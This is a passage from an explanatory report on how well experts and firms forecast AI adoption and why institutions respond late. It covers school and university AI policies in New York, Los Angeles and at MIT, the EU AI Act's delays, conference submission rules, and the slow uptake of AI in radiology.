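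In autumn 2025 the panel's median expert forecast that AI would assist 4% of work hours at the end of 2025, 8% at the end of 2027 and 18% at the end of 2030. The measured share was already 5.7% in August 2025, according to the training company AI CERTs, and the St. Louis Fed series was at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures suggest a share of about 6% at the end of 2025, so the panel's forecast was too low by about a third, even though it was made only a few months ahead.

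Most or all of that error came from the starting point. The survey gave panelists a share of 2.0% for September 2024, a figure from an early version of the economists' paper. A later version raised the estimate for late 2024 to 4.1%, slightly above the panel's forecast for the end of 2025.

It is less clear what the panelists would have forecast from the right baseline. They might have added the same number of percentage points or multiplied by the same factor, and the table shows both. Its last row extends the measured growth from late 2024 to mid-2026, first by the same number of points each year and then by the same percentage.

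| Share of work hours assisted by AI | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's median forecast | 2.0% (as shown to panelists) | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Same added points, revised baseline | 4.1% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 20.1% |
| Same multiples, revised baseline | 4.1% | 8.2% | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Measured, then extended | 4.1% | about 6% | 8–9% | 12–20% |

If panelists made their forecasts by adding percentage points to the baseline, the corrected forecast for 2025 is almost perfect. If they multiplied the baseline, they predicted growth that was too fast, but the low baseline obscured this. Either way, the apparent underestimate disappears. However, the survey's background text also gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is 3.4%, not 2.0%. Forecasts from panelists who relied on that range would have needed less correction.

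The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 can't be checked yet, and the original 18% is still plausible. The median expert saw a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 9% in 2030 and a similar chance that it would be above about 28%. Members of the public expected only 10%, which would be more accurate if the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year.

The share of work hours assisted by AI could become a misleading measure before then. One panelist asked how to count a brief that used to take five hours and now takes 30 minutes with AI. If the worker spends the saved time on something else without AI, the share of assisted hours falls even though AI has become more useful. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI's importance at work and still forecast that share wrongly.

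Businesses also predict their own adoption when the Census Bureau asks whether they expect to use AI in six months. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared those expectations with actual use for 2023 to 2026. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, their predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, although accuracy varied greatly between industries.

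Under the survey's old wording, an error of two points was about what a forecaster would have got by assuming no change. The adoption rate rose from about 7% in early 2025 to 10% that October, or roughly two points every six months. Under the new wording, it has risen about four points every six months, so an error of two points would now be a clear improvement on assuming no change.

The new wording also makes it harder to judge how well the firms predicted. It raised the measured rate by about seven points in November 2025, so predictions made just before the change would look too low even if every firm had done what it planned. The "learning curve" that Highfill and Samuels describe is plausible, because firms that have tried AI should know their own plans better. But a few years of data are not enough to tell whether firms learned to predict or growth became steadier for a while, and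 the Bureau of Economic Analysis calls for a longer series.

Firms were less reliable at predicting what AI would do for them. Highfill and Samuels checked whether the reasons early adopters gave in 2019 for using AI, such as automating tasks or widening their range of products, matched changes in industry data years later. They sometimes found a match, but often found no clear link. This is weak evidence that the adopters failed, because industry averages may not show what individual adopters achieved.

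The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 69 predictions, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, predictions about industry, which include adoption and products, did best, with seven hits out of ten. Predictions about investment and about geopolitics did worst, with one hit out of four each. These samples are so small that seven hits in ten is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

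The review's authors both choose and grade the predictions, so the overall hit rate is hard to interpret. The misses are more informative. Most were errors of timing, and the examples given were too early. In 2018, for instance, the review predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. People who follow AI closely can evidently expect companies and governments to act sooner than they do, even while other experts underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise.

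### Agreement on arrival, disagreement on effects

Forecasts of AI's economic effects depend on both what AI can do and how much it is used, and few have reached their target dates. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists and 52 AI specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, what they expected (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026).

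Economists and AI specialists had similar expectations about how capable AI would be by 2030. Respondents divided their probability between slow, moderate and rapid progress. Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61%, and AI specialists gave them 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the moderate scenario, AI can complete programming tasks that take a person five days and run research laboratories with some human help. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

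Economists nevertheless expected the economy to stay close to past trends. The median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, a little above official projections. Some pointed out that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and computers spread. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, or tasks where human labour would remain the bottleneck.

When Karger and colleagues broke down the experts' disagreement, they found that it came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would progress. A simplified version of an economist's forecast shows how the two can be separated:

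expected growth = P(rapid) × growth if rapid + (1 − P(rapid)) × growth otherwise

Suppose an economist expects growth of 2.3% without rapid AI progress and 3.5% with it. Giving rapid progress a 14% chance, the average in the survey, produces an overall forecast of 2.5%. Doubling that chance to 28% would raise the forecast to only 2.6%. Keeping the chance at 14% but doubling growth under rapid progress to 7% would raise it to 3.0%. Both 3.5% and 7% fall within economists' range for growth in 2050 after rapid progress, which ran from 1% to 7%.

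A finance ministry that asks economists only when advanced AI will arrive may miss most of their disagreement. It should also ask what they think would happen next, and through which steps. Their agreement about when it will arrive is not evidence that they are right, since experts have often underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve.

The expert survey reported by Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress when 2030 came. The average answer was 23%, which the researchers report as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But a panelist could give that answer and still feel almost sure that most of the panel would choose another description.

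### Does exponential growth bias explain the errors?

A popular explanation for underestimating AI is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of such a series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Often, two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. The errors were larger for faster growth, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

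To see how large such errors can be, take a quantity that has gone 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Five more doublings bring it to 512. Someone who keeps adding the last increase, 8, reaches only 56, about a ninth of the right answer. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did not simply draw straight lines, however. Their answers fitted a curve of roughly this form:

estimate = a × exp(b·r·t)

Here r is the true growth rate and t is time. The parameter b is below 1, which means people treat growth as slower than it is, and the multiplier a makes up for part of the error. If forecasters of AI had this bias, they would underestimate growth wherever it was exponential, and by more at longer horizons.

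The programming forecast fits this description best. Within weeks, the score reached a level that the median expert had not expected until 2030. But a percentage score cannot grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100. A forecaster who understands compounding can also misjudge when the steep part of an S-curve will begin. The Olympiad gold is harder still to attribute to the bias, because it was a single event with no series of past values to extend.

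The panel understood compounding, since its forecasts were often exponential where it had a growing series to extend. It forecast that the length of task AI can complete would rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. Its forecast for the share of work hours rose from 2% to 18% in just over six years, which is growth of about 42% a year, compared with about 28% a year in the measured series.

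Forecasts of private investment in AI were low for a different reason. One panelist calculated that the total would reach $242 billion in 2027 with linear growth and $360 billion with exponential growth. The median expert forecast was $200 billion, below even the linear projection. Many of those with low forecasts said they expected an investment bubble to burst. They may turn out to be wrong, but they deliberately predicted that the trend would change.

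The bias may still have contributed to the low benchmark forecasts, but nobody has tested that directly. A test could show the same series to two groups of forecasters and tell only one group that it measures AI. If both groups' forecasts were equally low, the likely problem would be arithmetic, but if only the informed group's forecasts were low, scepticism about AI would be a better explanation.

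Raising every AI forecast to correct for exponential growth bias would have improved an institution's forecasts for the Olympiad, but it could have made its estimates of AI use worse. Applying the panel's ninefold increase to the corrected baseline already gives 37% of work hours by 2030, about twice what even steady exponential growth at the measured rate would produce. A more recent figure for current use would have improved that forecast more than a better grasp of compounding.

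## Why institutions notice and respond to AI use late

Most institutions have no current figure for how much their members use AI. Members tend to start using it on their own, while the institution counts only the tools it has approved. After an event its leaders cannot ignore, they set up a committee, which writes a rule for the tools the committee members have tried. By the time the rule takes effect, the tools have often changed. This sequence is easiest to follow in education, because pollsters have asked students about AI every year since 2023.

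### Use that starts without permission

Unsanctioned use of earlier educational software was rare because schools had to buy and install it first, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. According to the OECD's *Exploring effective uses of generative artificial intelligence in education* (2026), the main difference from earlier educational AI is that students use the new tools outside school whether or not teachers and officials approve.

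The table shows how fast that happened. The American figures cover teenagers who used chatbots for schoolwork and come from Pew Research Center polls. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) compares those polls. The British figures cover undergraduates and come from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. They appear in Freeman's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (2025), HEPI's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (2026) and Times Higher Education's *'Near universal' student AI use leading to 'polarised views'*.

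| Survey year | US teenagers, for schoolwork | UK students, any use | UK students, for assessed work | UK students who put AI text into assessed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 26% | 66% | 53% | 3% |
| 2025 | 54% | 92% | 88% | 8% |
| 2026 | – | 95% | 94% | 12% |

Pew asked only about ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 but about chatbots in general in 2025, so some of the second doubling may come from the change in wording. The British surveys each had about a thousand respondents, and their commercial partner, Kortext, sells digital learning materials. Neither the sample size nor the partnership could explain a rise of 35 points in a year. If a British university had started drafting a rule after the 2024 survey and taken a year to finish, about three-quarters of the students who weren't using AI at the time of that survey would have started before the rule was ready.

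Asking people directly works less well once they have something to lose. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told a committee there that they feared false accusations of cheating with AI, according to the committee's report (MIT 2026). Survey researchers can instead use a list experiment, which estimates how many people broke a rule without asking any of them to admit it. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I studied in the library this week", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I used AI on an assignment that forbade it". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of students broke the rule.

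The method needs a large sample. Even with 500 students in each half, the margin of error is 12 percentage points either way if answers typically vary by about one statement. But a university that used the method every term could estimate when unsanctioned use passed, say, a quarter of its students. The time between that date and its leaders' first discussion of the subject is the delay at this first link.

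### Counting only what the institution approved

An administrator who counts accounts on the university's own AI tools will miss most users. In HEPI's 2026 survey, 95% of students used AI but only 38% said their university provided them with AI tools, so between 57% and 62% of all students used AI without a university tool. Much of this use is probably allowed, since a university can let students use their own ChatGPT accounts, but it still doesn't appear in the university's records.

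MIT also cannot see much of the AI use on its campus, although it knows more about AI than almost any other university. It runs a service called Parley, which gives everyone on campus up to $30 a month of free use of several companies' models. Its technical staff could in theory see every request. But MIT found that many students can spend $200 or more a month of their own money on better subscriptions, which Parley's logs would not show. The committee tried to fill this gap with a survey, which had a response rate of 12%. People with strong feelings for or against AI may have been more likely to answer.

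Institutions can also miss AI use because it may arrive inside a product they have already approved. In September 2026, New York City announced that it would discontinue or disable the AI components of more than 38 programs that its schools had previously allowed. At the press conference, a reporter said that the city had no list of the AI products in its schools earlier that summer. Mayor Zohran Mamdani replied that officials had now catalogued the ones they were stopping and the five they would allow (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

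The city checked software for data privacy and security before schools could use it, but the school system is only now building the capacity to assess bias or whether a product helps students learn, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. A reading program could therefore pass the check without anyone deciding whether children should be talking to an AI.

Suppliers also add AI to some software after an institution has approved it. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes predictive text that used to rely on older methods and now sometimes uses generative AI. A school could measure its delay in noticing such changes by counting the days between when a supplier switched on an AI feature, a date usually given in the release notes, and when the school added the feature to its own register. Poorly worded surveys can also miss AI use, and some professions have reasons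 not to look for it.

### From an incident to a committee to a rule

Institutions usually notice AI use only when something visible draws their attention to it. For schools, that was cheating in early 2023 and parents' complaints by 2026. Council Member Lincoln Restler told a New York press conference that there had been dozens of complaints the previous year about children talking to AI programs to learn to read. At MIT, the signs included emptier office hours and less activity in online class discussions.

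Incidents are a poor warning of AI use because most use never causes one. According to The Decoder, the most common uses of AI for assessed work among British students in the 2026 survey were having concepts explained (61%) and summarising articles (49%). Neither causes a scandal, though both may change how students learn. Institutions can also fail to respond to earlier warnings. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, recalled at the press conference that several years before ChatGPT, an app called Photomath could solve a photographed problem and write out the steps. The city's education department gave teachers no policy, so they had to deal with it on their own.

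*Universities are failing this AI moment* (Blekhman, 2026) describes how a university usually responds to AI: a task force, a report, a second committee to implement the report, a pilot in one unit and a review a year later. Changing a whole institution this way takes years, while AI changes within a semester. The dates of three committees suggest that this slow process is only part of why universities respond late. The dates come from Brown University's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations*, *Working Group on Scholarly Content and Generative AI* (Chandrakasan and Waitz, 2026) and the MIT teaching committee's own report.

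| Committee | Started | Months after ChatGPT's release | First results | Further months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, AI in teaching | March 2025 | 27 | Draft report, February 2026 | 11 |
| MIT, scholarly content and AI | April 2025 | 28 | August 2026 | 16 |
| MIT, AI in teaching | January 2026 | 37 | August 2026 | 7 |

In all three cases, most of the delay after ChatGPT's release came before the committee existed. The share was 64% for the MIT group on scholarly content and 84% for the MIT group on teaching. Three committees at two universities are a small sample, and counting from ChatGPT's release slightly overstates the delay, since no university needed a full policy in the first month after the release. Both universities may also have given other advice in the meantime. Still, starting a year earlier would have sped up a university's response more than hurrying the committee.

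Even after a report is finished, turning it into working rules takes time. The MIT committee's report is dated 13 August 2026. President Sally Kornbluth released it on 25 August and called the moment a watershed for the university (Kornbluth, 2026, *AI and education*). Instructors got resources for writing their own course policies the same day, with discussion sessions on 31 August and 2 September (Levy, 2026, *AI use policy and resources for instructors*). That left them very little time to redesign an autumn course.

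Changing the courses themselves will take longer. Many instructors told the MIT committee that even small changes to curriculum requirements were slow and burdensome. The committee asked for ways to revise courses without fixed, year-long reviews by several committees (Higher Ed Dive). When Brown's committee reported, many course syllabuses there still did not make clear what students were allowed to do with AI. Sample wording for the syllabuses came only in August 2026 (Brown University, 2026).

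The Manila Times' *AI adoption outpaces institutions* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that only half of American middle and high schools have an AI policy and only 6% of teachers call the policies clear. Because a published policy can be unclear, delay is better measured to the date when most of the people bound by it can correctly state what it allows. Measuring to the publication date will nearly always make the delay look shorter.

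AI tools keep changing while institutions work out their response. The MIT committee warned that corrections to its own proposals, even major ones, would be inevitable. It recommended a permanent committee to monitor developments and four course policies ranging from unrestricted AI use to a complete ban. The policies describe what a student may do instead of naming products, so a new model does not make them obsolete. The committee cautioned that a complete ban risks both missing violations and accusing innocent people, because nobody can police what students do outside class.

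### Whether a ban shows misjudgement

New York City's public school system, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in January 2023. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it. Officials cited concerns about cheating (Education Week, 2023) and about safety and accuracy (Bloomberg Law, *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban*, 2023). New York's block was milder than most headlines suggested, since schools could request access, as they could for YouTube.

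New York City schools' ban on ChatGPT lasted about four months. In May 2023, Chancellor David Banks announced that the city would encourage teachers and students to explore the technology. He wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the initial caution had been justified, but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked AI's potential and the fact that students would work in a world full of it. By September 2024, he had told an audience that AI could revolutionise the school system, according to Chalkbeat's *AI's new role in NYC schools* (2024).

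The city changed direction again under a new mayor and a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels. In March 2026 it issued guidance that let staff use AI for brainstorming, scheduling and similar work but not for grading or counselling (ABC7 New York, *New York City schools announce AI guidelines for educators, school leaders*, 2026). On 2 September it announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade (about age 14). It covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High schools may apply to try five approved programs, for at most 45 minutes a week per student.

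AI use among American teenagers kept rising between the 2023 block and the 2026 moratorium, while city policy moved from restriction to enthusiasm and back. The policy therefore cannot have simply followed how fast AI was spreading, and a ban alone is little evidence of what officials expected.

The officials' stated reasons are a better guide to whether they misjudged AI use. Banks conceded in 2023 that ChatGPT had caught the district off guard, meaning that officials had expected pupils to use it less than they did. Mamdani and Samuels made no such concession in 2026 and had no need to. Mamdani said that AI was already present in nearly every part of life and that teenagers were growing up surrounded by it. The moratorium rests on the view that young children learn by struggling with hard problems alongside teachers and classmates, and that they do not learn when a tool removes the struggle.

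That judgement about AI's effects on children could be wrong, but the number of children using AI neither supports nor refutes it. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits for pupils of this age, apart from research paid for by companies with something to sell. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essays to weaker critical thinking. Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* points to growing evidence on tutoring that should inform the debate. Given this evidence, a pause for young children and a supervised trial for older ones is defensible.

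A moratorium would be evidence of misjudgement if officials expected it to greatly reduce pupils' total use of AI and it didn't. When a reporter pointed out that pupils would use AI at home to cheat, Samuels agreed that the city had been dealing with this for years and promised teachers more support. Nobody at the press conference predicted how much use would fall. An anonymous survey of pupils before and after the moratorium would show whether it reduced their use of AI or only moved it out of school.

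The Los Angeles school district's earlier policy let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. In June 2026 the school board voted to limit screen time and set up a committee to recommend an AI policy by the following year. Senior staff then blocked generative AI on district devices for all students, an estimated 378,000, according to Dale, in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Board members learned of the block on 2 September, at the committee's first meeting.

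District staff had paused student AI use on their own authority, in the spirit of the screen-time vote. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that one board member had believed the previous year's policy still applied. None of the members quoted opposed the pause, though one was uneasy that it had not come from the board. The restriction came faster than the district's own leaders could keep up with. Students can still use AI on their own devices if they are not signed in to a district account.

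Both districts will also find it hard to define what they have banned. Google Search now summarises its results with generative AI by default, and Los Angeles responded by telling students not to interact with the summaries. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein to expect odd cases in which a tool turns out to contain generative AI that the policy's writers hadn't considered. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called it lazy to argue that schools should not try to restrict AI because it is everywhere, and thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Both can be right, because a district can turn off the chatbots and essay writers, which are what most parents object to, and still lose track of other tools that contain generative AI.

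### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows the same chain, with errors in both directions. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have regulated AI mainly by its intended purpose. Software that screens job applicants or marks exams would count as high-risk, and its makers would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Makers of chatbots would only have to ensure that people were told they were talking to a machine.

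The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which a developer trains once and others then adapt to many uses. OpenAI had released one, GPT-3, ten months earlier, and outside developers were already building on it. A model that can write a poem, screen a job application or draft a prescription has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit the proposal's categories.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
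| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | National governments agree a version that covers general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for the developers of such models |
| December 2023 | Governments and Parliament agree on the final rules |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
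| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | New starting dates for those duties |

National governments had been discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release and agreed their version of the law only six days after it, so ChatGPT alone doesn't quite explain why legislators took up the issue. That version left most of the detail for later. The specific duties, such as documenting a model and testing the most powerful ones for serious risks, came from the negotiations of 2023, when everyone involved was familiar with chatbots. ChatGPT's release therefore seems to have turned general-purpose AI from a side issue into a full chapter of the law.

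The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Ordinary legislative procedure accounted for much of that delay, which was shorter than the wait for a teaching committee at MIT.

The EU's second error was to misjudge how long its own preparations would take. The Act describes what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, but leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it must decide for itself what "appropriate" means and hope that regulators agree. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems.

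The amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first high-risk duties, which cover uses such as recruitment and exam marking, would have begun six days later, but the amendment moved them from August 2026 to December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028.

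These dates show roughly how far the EU overestimated its own speed. Counting from August 2024, it had planned 24 months of preparation for the first group and will now take 40, or two-thirds more. It had planned 36 months for the second group and will now take 48. The new dates could slip too. The missing standards are a form of complementary investment, and the EU expected them too soon.

The two errors make each other worse. Because the Commission underestimated general-purpose models, Parliament and governments had to add a chapter on them halfway through the legislative process. Because the standards are late, a school that buys exam-marking software in early 2027 will do so before the relevant duties apply, more than five years after the Commission proposed them.

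### When the volume doubles

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a theoretical computer science conference, noticed AI much sooner than the schools did because it could count the papers it received. The 2025 and 2026 editions each drew about 800 submissions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers wrote that they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They explained that AI tools had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it.

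STOC's organizers had warning from other conferences. Submissions had risen by 50% in a year at SODA, a conference on algorithms, and by 66% at ITCS, another theory conference. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. The lower end of STOC's forecast matches SODA's growth, and the upper end is a doubling.

The organisers set their rules before the deadline, without waiting for a disaster. No author could appear on more than five papers. Submissions would be public and carry their authors' names, so that people would be accountable for their work. Each paper also needed a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers could use AI, but authors had to disclose any substantial use.

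According to STOC, the public list shows 1,665 papers, slightly above the top of the forecast and more than double the earlier figure. The programme committee has 99 members, which works out to about eight papers each at 800 papers and nearly 17 each at 1,665. If every paper needs three reviews, each member has to write or arrange about 50. Watching all the videos once would take roughly 700 hours, though reviewers don't have to.

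The final number may be lower. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, papers without an uploaded video by 16 November count as withdrawn, and the list may still include some of them. The new rules may also have prevented a larger increase, but nobody can tell how many papers would have come without them. A limit of five papers per author restrains prolific authors but not newcomers who submit one each. The count also doesn't show that AI caused the whole increase. STOC's required disclosures could help clarify AI's role if authors are honest, because the committee could count the papers with substantial disclosed AI use.

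STOC's forecast was close, and the people who made it could both see the papers coming in and change the rules. A school system rarely has either advantage. Even with a good forecast and a prompt response, STOC's reviewers ended up with twice the work. AI can make reviewing harder even if no reviewer uses it, and the same is true for a teacher marking essays or an official reading comments on a proposed law.

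### The pacing problem

The tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it is called the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. It can be put as a subtraction:

useful life of a rule = time the tested tools stay typical − time from testing to application

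Suppose the AI tools in use today stay typical for a year. If a committee tests them now and its rule takes effect seven months later, the rule will match current tools for five months. If the work takes 16 months, as it did for MIT's group on scholarly content, the rule will already be four months out of date when it takes effect.

How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends on what it refers to. New York's 2023 block covered one website, and other chatbots that it didn't cover soon appeared. The 2026 moratorium covers all student-facing generative AI, whoever makes it. Rules about purposes usually last even longer, because a ban on letting AI decide who graduates makes sense whatever the software. But even these rules can become outdated. The EU's proposal regulated AI by purpose, and it did not work for a technology that had no particular purpose.

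Slowness also has its defenders. Waiting lets evidence build up, and a rule made in haste may entrench a first impression. The best example for this view is the EU's AI Act. If the Act had passed quickly in its 2021 form, Europe would have had a new AI law with no provisions on the models behind ChatGPT, and would have had to reopen it at once. Because the process was slow, the text was still open when the chatbots came. New York's first block, by contrast, took only about a month to impose, and the chancellor who lifted it four months later described the fear behind it as a reflex.

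This is a good argument for deliberating, but a much weaker defence of the delays in the table of committees, because most of that time passed before anyone had begun to deliberate. Waiting also doesn't produce evidence unless someone decides to run a study, and an institution that hasn't noticed people using AI won't run one. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, the mayor of New York City could still say that he knew of no independent study showing benefits for younger pupils.

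An institution that waits to set a policy also still has a rule in effect, even if it is unwritten. In New York, any program that passed a privacy check could give a six-year-old access to AI. According to Blekhman, some laboratories at the University of Chicago use AI for nearly everything and others forbid it. The university gives everyone free access to Claude, while the core social science courses ban AI, laptops and phones. Each choice may be sensible where it was made, but students who take classes under both approaches have to guess what is allowed.

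Brisport compared the moratorium with New York State's ban on mobile phones in schools, passed the year before, when legislators already had more than a decade of evidence of harm. Brisport was glad not to wait that long again. The comparison holds only if AI turns out to be as harmful to children as the senator believes phones are, and nobody yet knows whether it will. But it does show a drawback of waiting that defenders of slowness tend to leave out: a whole generation of pupils passed through school while the evidence on phones came in.

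Haste matters less when an institution can easily undo a rule. New York dropped its 2023 block with an announcement, and its moratorium expires after a year unless the city renews it. A panel of parents, teachers and outside experts is due to report in April 2027, in time for the next school year. STOC calls its rules experiments and can drop any of them for the 2028 edition. By contrast, the EU needed about eight months to change the starting dates in a law already in force, even though the Commission, most governments and much of industry supported the change.

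## Why successful demonstrations take years to become routine practice

Institutions that noticed chatbots late have expected other uses of AI years too soon, often because a system had done the job well in a test. Tests usually use cases chosen in advance, while a working service has to handle whatever cases arrive and fit in with the work around it. Somebody also has to pay for the service and answer for its mistakes. Radiology and driving show how long the move from test to routine use can take, because prominent people predicted specific dates for both and those dates have passed.

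### The arithmetic of reliability

Most jobs are chains of steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and errors occur independently, the chance of finishing without an error is

P = pⁿ

A process of 20 steps, each 99% reliable, finishes without error 82% of the time. Raising each step's reliability to 99.9% increases that to 98%.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
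|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

A system that succeeds 82% of the time can look excellent in a demonstration, because someone who watches three runs has a 55% chance of seeing no mistakes. But an insurer that uses it to process 1,000 claims a day will get about 180 wrong, and unless it can tell which ones, it has to check all 1,000. If each step were 99.9% reliable, about 20 claims would be wrong, but the insurer would still have to check all 1,000 to find them.

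Real errors are rarely independent. If a process has 20 steps that are each 99% reliable, 99% of runs are free of errors when all the steps fail on the same difficult cases, but only 80% are when no two errors fall in the same run. Staff or software can also catch mistakes before they do damage. A check that catches nine errors in ten raises 99% reliability to 99.9%, which helps as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. But someone has to check every case, including those that were right.

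Rare failures also take a long time to measure. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. A hospital that tries a tool on 300 scans and sees no serious mistake can rule out only failure rates above 1%. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to operate for years and drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly.

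### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to The New Republic, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI tools for radiology soon did well in tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and took less than a second per scan. In 2016, 25 AI products for radiology were on the American market, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). By the end of 2025, regulators had authorised 1,104, according to IntuitionLabs.

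Radiologists took up these products much more slowly than companies made them. Ridley reported in *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* that about a third of respondents to an American survey in spring 2020 used AI. Mousa cites an estimate of 48% for 2024, while Issue Number One puts routine use in 2025 at around 30%. These figures come from different questions, so they can't show a precise trend, but none suggests that use grew nearly as fast as the supply of products.

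Meanwhile, the number of active American radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), while caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa uses a lower figure, $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so real pay rose by roughly a tenth.

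The economist David Cutler disputes that demand is rising, and argued in 2026 that falling use of imaging had helped to avert a shortage of radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*. But the research behind his argument stopped in 2016. Gonzalez (2026), in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, cites Medicare data showing substantial growth in CT and MRI scans since then. Gonzalez writes for a radiology research institute, but the more recent data are a better guide to the years since Hinton's advice.

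If American hospitals had followed that advice for five years, they would have trained about 6,000 fewer radiologists, at the 2025 rate of some 1,200 training places a year. That is nearly a sixth of the 38,306 radiologists practising in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

### Why good test results saved so little work

Most radiology models answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest CT shows a lung nodule. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, and performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when another hospital tries the model. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples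 for bleeding.

Even an accurate tool can create work when the disease it detects is rare. Suppose 1 scan in 100 shows a certain disease, and the tool correctly classifies 95% of scans with the disease and 95% of those without it. In 10,000 scans, it will flag 95 real cases and 495 healthy patients, so only 16% of its warnings are right. A radiologist has to check all 590 and still look for the five cases that the tool missed. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a medical imaging centre at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that sorting true detections from false ones can slow radiologists down.

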